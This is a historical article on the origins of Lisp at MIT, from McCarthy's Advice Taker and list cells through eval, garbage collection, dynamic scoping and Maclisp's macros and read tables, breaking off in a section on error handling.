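# Lisp and the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory

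## Why McCarthy needed a new language, and how it stored lists

Lisp, short for "list processor", is a programming language that John McCarthy designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1958 and 1960. Most programs of the time did arithmetic, but McCarthy wanted programs that worked on symbols, such as algebraic formulas and sentences of logic. Research that represents knowledge as symbols and expressions, and manipulates them by explicit rules, later became known as symbolic AI, and Lisp became its usual language. The MIT group where Lisp began grew from a small project in 1958 into the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose programmers kept rebuilding the language after McCarthy left for Stanford in 1962.

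The program McCarthy had in mind was the Advice Taker, which he proposed in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958). People could improve it just by telling it things, with little knowledge of how it worked inside. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program starts from premises such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), rules about where one can walk and where one can drive, and the goal want(at(I, airport)). From sixteen premises it should deduce that walking to the car and then driving will reach the goal. The last deduction, do(go(desk, car, walking)), triggers the action.

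A program like this mostly takes sentences apart and builds new ones. Sentences contain other sentences, and the programmer can't predict how many there will be or how long they will get. McCarthy therefore needed a convenient way to write programs that work on expressions, and a way to store those expressions in memory.

### From IPL to a new language

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had already solved the memory problem. They used linked lists, which are chains of memory words in which each word points to an item and to the next word. A list can then grow by taking a spare word from anywhere in memory. They described IPL 2, the list-processing language used for their theorem prover, the Logic Theorist, in the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth meeting that first brought AI researchers together. IPL 2 ran on the JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation.

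McCarthy adopted IPL's lists but not the language itself. In *History of Lisp*, McCarthy (1979) recalled that IPL's form came from a JOHNNIAC loader that its designers happened to have. He preferred the idea behind FORTRAN, IBM's new language, which was to write calculations as algebraic formulas. In a formula, the result of one function can be the argument of another. With one function that returns the first part of an expression and another that returns the rest, a programmer can reach any subexpression by nesting the two.

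IBM soon gave him a chance to try this out. It was starting work on a program to prove theorems in plane geometry, with McCarthy as a consultant. The group considered translating IPL for its IBM 704 computer, but McCarthy suggested adding list functions to FORTRAN instead. Gelernter, Hansen and Gerberich described the result, FLPL, in *A Fortran-Compiled List-Processing Language*. They estimated that its routines ran about five times as fast as they would in an interpreted language like IPL. Two of its functions, XCARF and XCDRF, are recognisable ancestors of Lisp's car and cdr.

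Herbert Gelernter and Carl Gerberich also made an improvement that McCarthy had missed. He had thought of building a new list word as the job of a subroutine, which a program runs for its effect. They made the operation a function whose value is the address of the new word, so programmers could nest these operations too. But FLPL programs still had to erase lists they no longer needed, and the language had no conditional expressions or recursion.

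McCarthy got the idea for conditional expressions in 1957–58, while writing FORTRAN routines for legal chess moves. He found the language's IF statement awkward, so he wrote a function, XIF(M, N1, N2), whose value was N1 or N2 depending on whether M was zero. It made programs shorter, but FORTRAN computed all three arguments before entering the function, even though only one of N1 and N2 would be used. McCarthy solved this with the conditional expression, written (p1 → e1, ..., pn → en). The machine tests the conditions from left to right and computes only the expression that belongs to the first true one.

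This saves time, but it also makes recursion possible, that is, functions that call themselves. McCarthy (1960), in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, defined the factorial as

n! = (n = 0 → 1, T → n · (n − 1)!)

where T stands for "true". At n = 0 the machine takes the value 1 and never touches the second branch. Had XIF done the choosing, the machine would have gone on to compute (−1)!, then (−2)!, and would never have come back.

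McCarthy spent the summer of 1958 at IBM, where he chose the differentiation of algebraic formulas as a sample problem. He could write the program on paper but not in FLPL. He needed a new language because FORTRAN was difficult to change, both technically and politically. As he remembered it, the IBM group argued that recursion and conditional expressions were unnecessary.

He also got the means to build one. That autumn he became an assistant professor at MIT and started the MIT Artificial Intelligence Project with Marvin Minsky, then in the mathematics department. They had no written proposal when Jerome Wiesner, who directed the Research Laboratory of Electronics, asked what they needed. They requested a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch, and Wiesner asked them to supervise some of his six mathematics graduate students as well. Stoyan's *Early LISP History (1956-1959)*,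 drawing on the project's surviving memos, dates the start to 1 September 1958 and identifies the programmers as Steve Russell and Klim Maling. Nobody in the group knew how to write a compiler, and FORTRAN's had taken thirty person-years. They began by translating functions into the 704's assembly language by hand.

### Cells

The oddest names in Lisp come from the layout of the 704's memory. Each 36-bit word was divided into a 3-bit prefix, a 15-bit decrement, a 3-bit tag and a 15-bit address. Memory addresses were also 15 bits long, so one word could hold two pointers to other words. Special instructions moved the two 15-bit fields to and from the machine's index registers, so programs could reach them easily.

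The function car fetches the "contents of the address part of register", and cdr fetches the "contents of the decrement part of register", where "register" means a word of memory. A word that holds a pointer in each of these parts is called a cell. The function cons, short for "construct", takes a free cell, fills in both pointers and returns the cell's address.

McCarthy's first design was much more cluttered. *An Algebraic Language for the Manipulation of Symbolic Expressions*, the project's first memo, from September 1958, included functions for every part of the word, down to single bits, and several functions for building cells. After some weeks of hand translation, he dropped nearly all of them. The language then had only 15-bit addresses to handle, so programmers no longer needed to declare what kind of data a variable held.

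The list (A (B C) D) has three elements, the second of which is itself a list. It takes five cells, drawn here with the car on the left and the cdr on the right:

```
[ A | *-]--> [ * | *-]--> [ D | NIL ]
               |
               v
             [ B | *-]--> [ C | NIL ]
```

The top row has one cell for each element. The car of a cell points to the element and the cdr to the rest of the list, and the symbol NIL marks the end. To get C from the list L, a program computes car[cdr[car[cdr[L]]]]. A, B, C and D are atoms, symbols that the language treats as indivisible. Each atom has a single record in memory, so the machine can test whether two atoms are the same by comparing addresses. The record holds the atom's printed name, among other things.

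With this arrangement, adding an element to the front of a list takes only one new cell, however long the list is. Two lists can also share a tail. But the program can't jump to the hundredth element; it has to follow the chain. McCarthy conceded in the memo that the language was not so convenient for lists of fixed length.

### The differentiation problem

In list form, the formula X(X + A)Y is (TIMES X (PLUS X A) Y). The operator comes first, so a program can identify the type of expression from its first element. The function diff in the 1960 paper finds the derivative with respect to X by three rules. The derivative of an atom is ONE if the atom is X and ZERO otherwise. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives of its terms. The derivative of a product is a sum of products, one for each factor, with that factor replaced by its derivative.

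Here there are three factors. For the first, diff replaces X by ONE and keeps the others. For the second it has to differentiate (PLUS X A), so it calls itself, applies the rule for sums and gets (PLUS ONE ZERO). The third factor, Y, becomes ZERO. The result printed in the paper is a list that starts with PLUS and continues with these three products, shown here without the commas that McCarthy then put between elements:

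| Factor differentiated | Product in the result |
|---|---|
| X | (TIMES ONE (PLUS X A) Y) |
| (PLUS X A) | (TIMES X (PLUS ONE ZERO) Y) |
| Y | (TIMES X (PLUS X A) ZERO) |

This is correct but unsimplified, and a person would write (2X + A)Y. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, who was visiting MIT that year, discussed simplification in a November 1958 memo.

The recursion follows from the problem, since the parts of a formula are formulas. But a sum can have any number of terms, so diff also needs a way to do the same thing all along a list. McCarthy introduced maplist for this purpose:

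maplist[m; f] = [null[m] → NIL; T → cons[f[m]; maplist[cdr[m]; f]]]

If the list m is empty, the result is empty. Otherwise maplist applies the function f to m, does the same for the rest of m, and joins the results into a new list. The function receives the whole remaining list, not just its first element, which matters for products. In (TIMES X X), both factors are the same symbol, so the program has to use their positions to determine which one to differentiate.

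Since maplist takes a function as an argument, the programmer needs a way to write functions down. McCarthy borrowed the λ-notation of the logician Alonzo Church. A lambda expression lists a function's variables and gives the expression to compute, so λ[[z]; diff[car[z]; x]] is the function that takes a list z and differentiates its first element. McCarthy took only the notation, and admitted that he hadn't understood the rest of Church's book.

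McCarthy remembered that the differentiation problem led him to λ, but the documents complicate this account. Stoyan found that McCarthy was already proposing Church's notation for the international language ALGOL in the spring of 1958. The notation is then missing from the September memo, where maplist has three arguments: a list, the name of a variable, and an expression containing that variable. It returns in the second memo because McCarthy had tried to write maplist in assembly language and found no convenient way to pass it the variable's name. McCarthy himself was surprised when he heard of his early ALGOL proposals. Stoyan suspects that a better date for the first memo might explain the discrepancy.

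### Garbage collection

The differentiation program also leaves unwanted lists behind, and its definition doesn't erase them. Explicit erasures would have cluttered a short, clear definition and could have damaged the result. In the result above, (PLUS X A) appears in two of the products, but the program doesn't copy it. Both products point to the cells of the original formula, so erasing that formula by hand would corrupt its derivative.

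IPL and FLPL programmers faced this danger. FLPL marked every list entry as either owned or "borrowed", and programmers were not to erase an original while a borrower remained. Stoyan (1980) reports in *The History of LISP* that when such bookkeeping failed in IPL, the program often ran for a long time with damaged lists before it stopped, and by then its error messages were corrupted too. McCarthy's first memo still had functions for erasing lists, and its version of diff copied the factors it kept.

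One way to automate the job is to store in each cell a reference count, the number of pointers to it, and to free the cell when the count falls to zero. The two pointers in each of the 704's words left only six bits unused, three in the prefix and three in the tag, and the decrement separated them. McCarthy judged that reference counts would not fit without a drastic change to how lists were stored. George Collins later used them on a machine with 48-bit words.

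The alternative was garbage collection, which needs only one spare bit per cell, the sign. At the start, all free cells form one chain, the free-storage list, and cons takes cells from the front. The program keeps the addresses of the lists it is using in a fixed set of places called base registers. Suppose memory has six cells and there are two base registers, P and Q.

The program builds (A B C) in cells 1 to 3, working from the end, and points P at cell 3. Then it uses cell 4 to put D in front of (B C) and points P there instead. In cells 5 and 6 it builds (E F) for Q, finishes with it and sets Q to NIL. Memory now looks like this:

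| Cell | car | cdr | Can the program reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | NIL | yes, through cell 2 |
| 2 | B | cell 1 | yes, through cell 4 |
| 3 | A | cell 2 | no |
| 4 | D | cell 2 | yes, from P |
| 5 | F | NIL | no |
| 6 | E | cell 5 | no |

The collector starts only when the next call to cons finds the free-storage list empty. It follows every chain of cars and cdrs from the base registers and marks each cell it reaches by making its sign negative. From P it marks cells 4, 2 and 1. It stops following a path when it reaches a cell it has already marked. Then it sweeps through memory from one end to the other. Cells 3, 5 and 6 are still positive, so it links them into a new free-storage list, and it makes the other three positive again. The call to cons takes cell 3, and the program continues. Cells 1 and 2, which began as part of the abandoned list (A B C), survive because (D B C)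 uses them.

On the real machine the free-storage list began with about 15,000 words, and McCarthy put the time for one collection at several seconds. Each collection therefore had to recover at least several thousand words, or the program would spend most of its time collecting. The timing looks like an estimate, because *Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, had printed both figures in April 1959. A listing of the system from 15 May 1959 contains no collector, and according to Stoyan, Daniel Edwards wrote the first working one in June or July of that year. The *LISP Preliminary Programmer's Manual* of January 1960, by McCarthy, Brayton and colleagues, also credits Edwards with the program.

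The origin of the idea is less certain. In his 1979 history, McCarthy describes it as a decision made in the project's early months, which the group could postpone implementing because it was running only toy examples. Two members of the group, Paul Abrahams and Klim Maling, remembered Roland Silver proposing it first. After discussing it with Silver, McCarthy convinced Stoyan that the idea was McCarthy's own. Stoyan also dates it later than McCarthy does, and supposes that it came up when the first interpreter ran out of free words.

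### The stack

Recursion also created a problem with memory. A subroutine on the 704 kept its intermediate results in fixed words of memory. When diff is halfway through a product and calls itself on (PLUS X A), the inner call would use the same words and overwrite the outer call's place in the list.

Lisp solved this with a pair of routines, SAVE and UNSAVE, and a reserved block of memory that McCarthy called the public push-down list, which programmers now call a stack. When a recursive function starts, it calls SAVE, which copies the words of memory that the function is about to use into the first unused part of the block and moves an index forward. Before the function returns, UNSAVE copies them back and moves the index back. This preserves each call's values, however deeply the calls are nested.

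IPL built its stacks out of list cells, and programmers had to work them explicitly. McCarthy stored his in consecutive words of memory for speed. Stoyan reports that he first thought of giving every function a private stack but soon settled on a single one for all of them. The group had fixed these conventions by the end of October 1958, in the same memo that first used the name LISP. The garbage collector had to treat a list as still in use even if its only pointer was on the stack, saved there by a function waiting for an inner call to finish. McCarthy and colleagues reported that about twenty hand-translated routines and a simple version of the differentiation program were working on the 704 by April 1959.

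## The 1960 paper and the evaluator that became the language

As McCarthy simplified Lisp, he noticed that it had become a neat way to define computable functions in general. He decided to write a paper presenting it as both a programming language and a tool for the theory of computation. *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine* (McCarthy 1959), the project's Memo 8, gave a first version in March 1959. The revised paper appeared in print in April 1960.

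### Expressions and the functions on them

Lisp's data are S-expressions, short for symbolic expressions. McCarthy needed only two rules to define them:

1. Every atom is an S-expression.
2. If a and b are S-expressions, then the pair (a . b) is one too.

A pair corresponds to a cell in memory, so the list (A B C) is an abbreviation for (A . (B . (C . NIL))).

Memo 8 had treated lists as basic and included pairs only at the end, in a variant called binary Lisp. It also gave car, cdr and cons the friendlier names first, rest and combine. Dai (2015), in *The Mysteries of Lisp*, considers the adoption of binary Lisp a step backwards. Programs could now build chains that ended in an atom other than NIL, so functions that expected a list had to check for this or trust their input. The old names also came back, because existing users kept them.

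Five elementary functions work on these expressions:

| Function | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| atom[x] | T if x is an atom, otherwise F | atom[(X . A)] = F |
| eq[x; y] | T if x and y are the same atom, F if they are different atoms | eq[X; A] = F |
| car[x] | the first half of the pair x | car[(X . A)] = X |
| cdr[x] | the second half of the pair x | cdr[(X . A)] = A |
| cons[x; y] | the pair (x . y) | cons[X; A] = (X . A) |

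They obey three laws: car[cons[x; y]] = x, cdr[cons[x; y]] = y, and, if x is not an atom, cons[car[x]; cdr[x]] = x.

Nested calls to these functions can only reach fixed positions in an expression. With conditional expressions and recursion, they can define every computable function. McCarthy's first example, ff, finds the first atom in an expression, however deep it lies:

ff[x] = [atom[x] → x; T → ff[car[x]]]

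This definition works because it gives the function a name. A lambda expression has no name, so nothing inside it can refer to the whole expression. Nathaniel Rochester therefore invented `label`. In `label[ff; λ[[x]; ...]]`, any `ff` inside the lambda expression means the function itself. David Park, another member of the group, pointed out that lambda expressions alone could achieve the same result in a more complicated way.

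### Programs as data

The definitions above are M-expressions, or meta-expressions, the notation in which McCarthy expected people to program. But if a Lisp function is to work on other Lisp functions, those functions have to be S-expressions. The paper gives six rules of translation:

| | M-expression | S-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | (A . B) | (QUOTE (A . B)) |
| Variable or function name | x, car | X, CAR |
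| Function call | cons[x; y] | (CONS X Y) |
| Conditional expression | [p → x; q → y] | (COND (P X) (Q Y)) |
| Lambda expression | λ[[x; y]; e] | (LAMBDA (X Y) E) |
| Label | label[f; e] | (LABEL F E) |

In M-expressions, a small x is a variable and a capital X is an atom that stands for itself. S-expressions had only capitals, so cons[x; X] would become (CONS X X) and the difference would disappear. QUOTE preserves it in (CONS X (QUOTE X)), which joins the value of the variable X to the atom X. In the same way, (CAR X) is an instruction to compute something, while (QUOTE (CAR X)) stands for the two-atom list (CAR X).

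In this notation, ff becomes:

```
(LABEL FF (LAMBDA (X)
  (COND ((ATOM X) X)
        ((QUOTE T) (FF (CAR X))))))
```

The program is now an ordinary list, so another program can take it apart with car and cdr, as diff did with formulas. Graham (2002), in *The Roots of Lisp*, counts this use of one data structure for both code and data among McCarthy's key ideas. Yet McCarthy devised the notation only for the paper and did not expect anyone to write programs in it. The paper put commas between list elements, but according to a story Stoyan repeats, the printing program left them out by mistake and people found the lists easier to read.

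### How eval works

The function eval[e; a] computes the value of the expression e. Its second argument, a, is a list of pairs that records what each variable currently stands for. What eval does depends on the form of e:

| Form of e | What eval does |
|---|---|
| an atom | finds the atom's first entry on the list a and takes the value there |
| (QUOTE x) | takes x as it stands |
| (ATOM x), (CAR x) or (CDR x) | evaluates x and applies the function to the result |
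| (EQ x y) or (CONS x y) | evaluates x and y and applies the function to the results |
| (COND (p1 e1) ... (pn en)) | hands the branches to evcon |
| (f x1 ... xn), where f is any other atom | evaluates the arguments, puts f's entry on the list in place of f, and evaluates the new expression |
| ((LABEL f E) x1 ... xn) | adds f and the whole LABEL expression to the front of the list, then evaluates (E x1 ... xn) |
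| ((LAMBDA (v1 ... vn) E) x1 ... xn) | evaluates the arguments, adds each variable and its value to the front of the list, then evaluates E |

The function eval uses two short helper functions. The first, evcon, evaluates the conditions in a conditional expression in order until one is true, then evaluates the corresponding expression. The second, evlis, evaluates each argument in a list and returns a list of the results. Each helper calls eval on the first item and then, if any work remains, calls itself on the rest of the list. The function apply[f; args] takes a function and a list of arguments. It puts QUOTE around each argument, puts f in front, and passes the result to eval with an empty list of pairs.

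McCarthy illustrated this by applying ff to (A . B). In the steps below, φ stands for the whole LABEL expression and ψ for the LAMBDA expression inside it.

| Expression | List of pairs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| (φ (QUOTE (A . B))) | NIL | LABEL adds FF |
| (ψ (QUOTE (A . B))) | ((FF φ)) | LAMBDA adds X, with the value (A . B) |
| (COND ...) | ((X (A . B)) (FF φ)) | evcon tries the first condition |
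| (ATOM X) | the same | (A . B) is not an atom, so F |
| (QUOTE T) | the same | T, so evcon takes this branch |
| (FF (CAR X)) | the same | FF stands for φ, and (CAR X) gives A |
| (φ (QUOTE A)) | the same | LABEL adds FF again, and LAMBDA adds X with the value A |
| (COND ...) | ((X A) (FF φ) (X (A . B)) (FF φ)) | evcon tries the first condition |
| (ATOM X) | the same | the first X on the list is A, an atom, so T |
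| X | the same | A |

The inner call puts a new entry for X in front of the outer call's entry without erasing it, and eval always uses the first entry it finds.

The printed definition, however, fails on this example. For (FF (CAR X)) it produces (φ A), without the QUOTE. The LAMBDA case then evaluates the argument a second time, searches the list for a value of A, and finds none. Passing the argument on unevaluated would fix this error, since the LAMBDA case evaluates it anyway. In the paper's own trace, McCarthy added the missing QUOTE. That trace follows the April 1959 definition, reproduced in *Early LISP Part II (Apply redux)* (2021), in which a variable's entry is an expression that eval still has to evaluate. McCarthy added a note in 1995 that the printed version "isn't quite right".

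### A universal function

Logicians usually define computability with Turing machines, imaginary devices that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape, together with that machine's input, and imitates it step by step. The Lisp function apply has the same role, so one fixed program can run every program in the language. Given the S-expression for any Lisp function and a list of arguments, apply should return the value that the function would return. If the function never finishes, neither does apply.

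McCarthy wrote eval to show that a program that can run any other program is shorter and easier to understand in Lisp than as a Turing machine. In Memo 8, he also simulated Turing machines in Lisp to prove that Lisp could compute everything they could. The formula for moving the tape ran to many lines, and he told readers not to be alarmed by its "monstrous size". He added that the proof was out of place anyway if Lisp functions were the better foundation for the theory of computation.

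Theorists also study programs that take other programs as input, often by encoding each program as a number, which is called Gödel numbering. The encoding is unnecessary in Lisp, because a function's S-expression can itself be an argument. McCarthy used this to prove that no Lisp function can decide whether any given function will finish.

If such a function, def, existed, one could write a function g that takes the S-expression of a function f and uses def to check whether f finishes when given its own S-expression. If f doesn't finish, g returns 1; otherwise, g tries to take the first element of the empty list, which has no value. When g is given its own S-expression, if it has a value, then it has none, and if it has none, then its value is 1. Both cases are contradictions, so def can't exist.

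The argument is the same as for Turing machines, but building it from scratch takes only a few lines. McCarthy recalled that the paper had no influence on theorists because it didn't address the questions that interested them. They rarely had to write out particular functions, so it hardly mattered to them that Turing machines were awkward to program.

### Russell's interpreter

Steve Russell realized that if he translated eval into machine code by hand, as the group had done with other functions, the 704 could run any Lisp program written as an S-expression. McCarthy objected because he had meant eval for reading. In a 1974 talk quoted by Stoyan, he remembered telling Russell, "you're confusing theory with practice". Russell went ahead, fixed bugs, and advertised the result as a Lisp interpreter, which McCarthy agreed it was.

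The group had planned a compiler, which translates a whole program into machine code before it runs. According to the 1960 paper, compiled functions ran about 60 times as fast as interpreted ones. But the interpreter worked, and programmers could use it to test functions before compiling them.

The evaluator also settled what Lisp looked like. McCarthy still expected to define M-expressions precisely and have the machine translate them into S-expressions, but nobody finished this work. Keypunches lacked some of the characters M-expressions needed, and a new generation of programmers came to prefer S-expressions. Dai argues that they had little reason to switch, since the translation changed only the notation and made nothing easier to express. This seems right, but the lack of a translator must have mattered too, because programmers could run only code written in S-expressions.

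McCarthy regretted some of the details that the evaluator fixed in the language. COND needed more parentheses than necessary, and the number zero stood for both the empty list and "false". One benefit was that Lisp programs could build other programs as lists and pass them to eval. Maclisp's programmers later used the same idea to extend the language with macros. By 1979 McCarthy thought that Lisp might owe its survival to its programs being lists, a feature that everyone, including him, had regarded as a disadvantage.

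### When the interpreter first ran

The surviving documents show a slower development than McCarthy's account, in which Russell read eval in the paper and promptly programmed it. Memo 4, from late October 1958, already contains a function called apply. It takes a function written as a list beginning with SUBFUN and substitutes the arguments for the variables, but doesn't evaluate the result. It reports an error for any other kind of function. A December 1958 report from MIT's Computation Center mentions that a routine for applying functions described by symbolic expressions had been programmed but not yet debugged.

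The first complete eval on record is in Memo 8, dated 4 March 1959. It substitutes arguments for variables throughout the body of a function instead of using a list of pairs. On 13 March McCarthy issued a correction. He had swapped two symbols for "true" in evcon, and the substitution also changed atoms inside quoted expressions. For example, (EQ X (QUOTE X)) tests whether the value of X is the atom X, but Memo 8's eval would replace both Xs and so change the test.

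Stoyan argues that a few test runs would have exposed errors like these. He believes that the eval in Memo 8 is the routine designed in December, though Russell disagreed. Stoyan also doubts that anyone had translated it into machine code by then. Park remembered a running interpreter when he joined in November 1958, but he may have been thinking of Memo 4's apply and the other hand-translated functions. The firmest evidence is the April 1959 progress report, in which McCarthy and colleagues described apply as hand-translated, tested and in use. The Computer History Museum's *Stephen Russell discusses his personal history with the PDP-1* (2005) credits Russell with hand-compiling the first two versions of the interpreter. That would fit the change from substitution to a list of pairs that spring, but the museum doesn't date the two versions.

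### Dynamic scoping and FUNARG

McCarthy introduced the list of pairs because substitution goes wrong when different functions use the same variable name. The list caused a similar problem when programs passed functions as arguments.

The eval of 1960 has no case for a LAMBDA expression that is itself an argument. It would take LAMBDA for the name of a function and look for it on the list. Programmers got around this by quoting the expression. But a quoted function is only a list, with no record of what its free variables meant where the programmer wrote it. A free variable is one that the function uses but doesn't list among its own variables, such as Y in (LAMBDA Y). Consider this program:

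```
((LAMBDA (Y)
   ((LAMBDA (F)
      ((LAMBDA (Y) (F)) (QUOTE 2)))
    (QUOTE (LAMBDA () Y))))
 (QUOTE 1))
```

The program binds Y to 1 and makes a function F that returns Y. Then it binds Y to 2 and calls F. The list of pairs is now ((Y 2) (F (LAMBDA Y)) (Y 1)). To find the value of Y, eval takes the first entry for Y, so the answer is 2. This is dynamic scoping, in which the meaning of a free variable depends on where the program calls the function. Under lexical scoping, it depends on where the programmer wrote the function, and the answer would be 1.

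James Slagle, a student working on a program for symbolic integration, ran into the problem when he wrote a function, testr, to search an expression x for a part with some property. It searches the cdr of x first and passes along a second function, which searches the car of x if the first search fails. Suppose x is (A . B) and the search is for A. Testr binds x to B, searches there, and fails. It then calls the second function, which takes the car of x. But x is still bound to B, an atom, which has no car.

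When Slagle complained, McCarthy assumed the problem was an ordinary bug that Russell would soon fix. Russell and Daniel Edwards told him the difficulty was fundamental. Their fix, FUNARG, which Patrick Fischer may have helped devise, packages a function with the list of pairs in force when the program creates it, and eval uses that list when it later runs the function. In the example above, F would carry the list ((Y 1)) and return 1.

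McCarthy admitted that he understood FUNARG only some years later, and he came to think it more comprehensive than the solutions in ALGOL compilers of the time. Stoyan calls it half-hearted because it did not change how the language treated functions. Most programmers wrote separate, named functions, in which the problem rarely arose, so they used FUNARG only in exceptional cases. Many came to regard dynamic scoping as part of Lisp. But compilers usually treated variables lexically for speed, so a program could behave differently once compiled. According to Stoyan, many Lisp programmers learned what lexical scoping could do only from Scheme, a later MIT dialect.

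### Was Lisp built on the lambda calculus?

Histories of programming often trace Lisp to the lambda calculus, Church's formal system for defining functions and computing with them by substitution. *A Brief History of Functional Programming*, for example, presents the lambda calculus as the foundation of all functional languages. Lisp's LAMBDA comes from Church, and the substitution in Memo 8's eval resembles his basic rule of computation.

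McCarthy borrowed Church's lambda notation without understanding the rest of Church's book, and he wasn't tempted to implement Church's more general way of defining functions. He used conditional expressions where Church used functions that act on other functions. Stoyan also concludes that McCarthy never based Lisp's implementation on the rules of the lambda calculus.

The interpreter's behaviour supports them. In the lambda calculus, renaming a function's own variable throughout the function doesn't change its meaning, and McCarthy stated this rule in the 1960 paper. The inner (LAMBDA (Y) (F)) in the program above doesn't use its variable, so changing it to (LAMBDA (Z) (F)) should make no difference, but with the 1960 eval it changes the answer from 2 to 1.

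## Maclisp: how MIT made Lisp fast and extensible

Lisp spread to other computers through Lisp 1.5, whose manual MIT published in 1962. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote its compiler entirely in Lisp. They ran it in the interpreter on its own definition, so it translated itself into machine code. In a memo listed in the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family*, they called it the first compiler to have compiled itself in this way. tagbody's *The First Lisp Compiler* reports that compiled functions ran about 40 times faster than interpreted ones, partly because the interpreter wasn't especially efficient.

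MIT's next Lisp, Maclisp, grew out of one that L. Peter Deutsch, a high-school student, had written to fit into the 4,096 words of memory on a PDP-1, a computer made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Richard Greenblatt and other members of MIT's Tech Model Railroad Club studied his program when they helped DEC write a Lisp for the new PDP-6 in 1964. According to Greenblatt's recollections, published by the Computer History Museum, he and Stuart Nelson wrote the more sophisticated compiler that turned the PDP-6 system into Maclisp. The name comes from Project MAC, which the AI group was then part of.

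Jon L White took over the compiler in 1969 and kept a log of every change to the language until he left MIT in 1981. Jeffrey Golden joined him in 1970 to work on fast arithmetic. David Moon worked on a version for MIT's Multics operating system and wrote the 1974 reference manual. Guy Steele rebuilt much of the storage and input/output systems.

The PDP-6 and its successor, the PDP-10, suited Lisp unusually well. As Steele and Gabriel explain in *The Evolution of Lisp*, addresses had 18 bits and words had 36, so a cell's two pointers exactly filled one word. Special instructions handled each half of a word separately, which made car and cdr very fast. Other instructions worked directly on stacks, which had required the SAVE and UNSAVE routines on the IBM 704. Maclisp's programmers added to these advantages by writing the system's core in assembly language. According to Maxima's *Notes on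 implementation style*, they were pleased to cut the inner loop of NREVERSE, which reverses a list, from six instructions to three.

### Shallow binding

The 1960 interpreter found a variable's value by searching a list of variable-value pairs from the front. The search took longer the more bindings the program had added since binding that variable. Lisp 1.5's compiler could avoid the search by giving a variable a fixed place in memory, but interpreted functions didn't use that location. If compiled and interpreted functions shared a variable, the compiled code had to call eval to read it, which was much slower.

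Greenblatt thought it inelegant to have two kinds of variable. In 1966, according to White (1977), in *LISP*, he suggested abandoning the list of pairs. Each symbol now had a value cell, a place in memory that always held its current value, and both compiled and interpreted code used it. This method is called shallow binding. Suppose X is 5, and a program calls a function F that has its own variable X, with 7 as the argument:

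| Stage | Value cell of X | Saved on the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 5 | nothing |
| F starts | 7 | X was 5 |
| F calls other functions that use X | 7 | X was 5 |
| F returns | 5 | nothing |

Reading X now takes one memory access, no matter how many functions are waiting to finish, but the program has to save and restore a value at every binding. Maclisp kept dynamic scoping, so a function called by F still sees F's X, and programs give the same results as they did with the list of pairs.

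But the change weakened FUNARG, the remedy for dynamic scoping, because there was no longer a list of pairs to package with a function. White acknowledges that the faster design limited what programmers could do with functions passed as arguments.

### Macros

Some operations can't be ordinary functions. Suppose a programmer wants (INC N) to add 1 to the variable N. If N is 5, an ordinary function receives only the number 5, not the variable it needs to change.

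Lisp 1.5 already had a solution, the special form, which receives its arguments unevaluated. In Maclisp, a programmer could define one as a FEXPR:

```
(DEFUN INC FEXPR (ARGS)
  (SET (CAR ARGS) (+ (EVAL (CAR ARGS)) 1)))
```

For (INC N), ARGS is the list (N). The function calls EVAL to get the value of N, adds 1, and stores the result. This works in the interpreter but causes problems for a compiler. To translate a special form well, the compiler needs information about what that form does with its arguments. A compiled function may also keep the value of N on the stack instead of in the value cell that EVAL would read.

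Hart proposed macros in 1963 to avoid the need for most special forms. A macro is a function that takes a piece of program and returns another piece to run in its place. In Maclisp, INC could be:

```
(DEFUN INC MACRO (CALL)
  (LIST 'SETQ (CADR CALL)
        (LIST '+ (CADR CALL) 1)))
```

The quotation mark is short for QUOTE, and CADR takes the second element of a list. The expansion goes as follows:

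1. The system finds (INC N) and binds CALL to that whole list.
2. (CADR CALL) gives the symbol N.
3. The inner LIST builds (+ N 1).
4. The outer LIST builds (SETQ N (+ N 1)), an ordinary assignment.

The compiler then translates the assignment, so it needs no special code for INC. The macro can also use all of Lisp to compute its result, whereas many macro systems of the time could only fill in a template.

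Writing large macros this way was tedious, and each group of Maclisp users developed its own tools for it. In 1979 Maclisp adopted a standard notation from the dialect for MIT's Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp. INC became:

```
(DEFMACRO INC (VAR)
  `(SETQ ,VAR (+ ,VAR 1)))
```

The backquote marks a template, and each comma marks a place where Lisp inserts a value. Steele and Gabriel write that this started a new surge of language extension, because programmers at different sites could now share their constructs.

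Macros also had drawbacks. The interpreter expanded a macro call each time it reached the call, so programmers began to overwrite the call in memory with its expansion. This saved time, but calls that had already been overwritten would not reflect later changes to the macro.

Names could also collide. Suppose (SWAP A B) exchanges two variables by expanding into:

```
((LAMBDA (TEMP) (SETQ A B) (SETQ B TEMP)) A)
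```

If a programmer writes (SWAP TEMP Y), the macro's own TEMP hides the programmer's, and neither variable changes. An example in Hart's memo already avoided such collisions by generating a fresh name, but macro writers had to remember to do this.

### Read tables

Macros change a program after Lisp has read it as a list, but Maclisp also let programmers change how Lisp read the text. White proposed a programmable reader in 1968, and it was working by the summer of 1969. Its read table records how to treat each character, for example as a space or as part of a name. A programmer can also attach a function to a character. When the reader reaches that character, it calls the function, which can read more of the text and return any Lisp object. The abbreviation 'X for (QUOTE X) can work this way.

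Vaughan Pratt, an MIT professor, went further with CGOL, an alternative notation for Maclisp that let programmers write formulas such as (-b+sqrt(b\*\*2-4\*a\*c))/(2\*a). In *LISP* (1977), a brief urging his department to teach Lisp, Pratt described a student whose program checked proofs about other programs. The student found typing statements in standard Lisp notation painfully slow. Pratt took one afternoon to implement the notation they used in class, then loaded it alongside the student's program, which he had not read and did not change.

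CGOL did not replace S-expressions. Steele and Gabriel count it among many attempts to give Lisp a conventional notation, none of which achieved lasting acceptance. They suspect that Lisp programmers disliked notations that made programs look less like the lists representing them.

### CATCH and THROW

Lisp 1.5 had a special form, ERRSET, for running code that might fail. If the code finished normally, ERRSET returned a list containing its value. If an error occurred, ERRSET returned NIL and the program carried on. Maclisp added ERR, which let a program signal an error itself and choose the value ERRSET would return.

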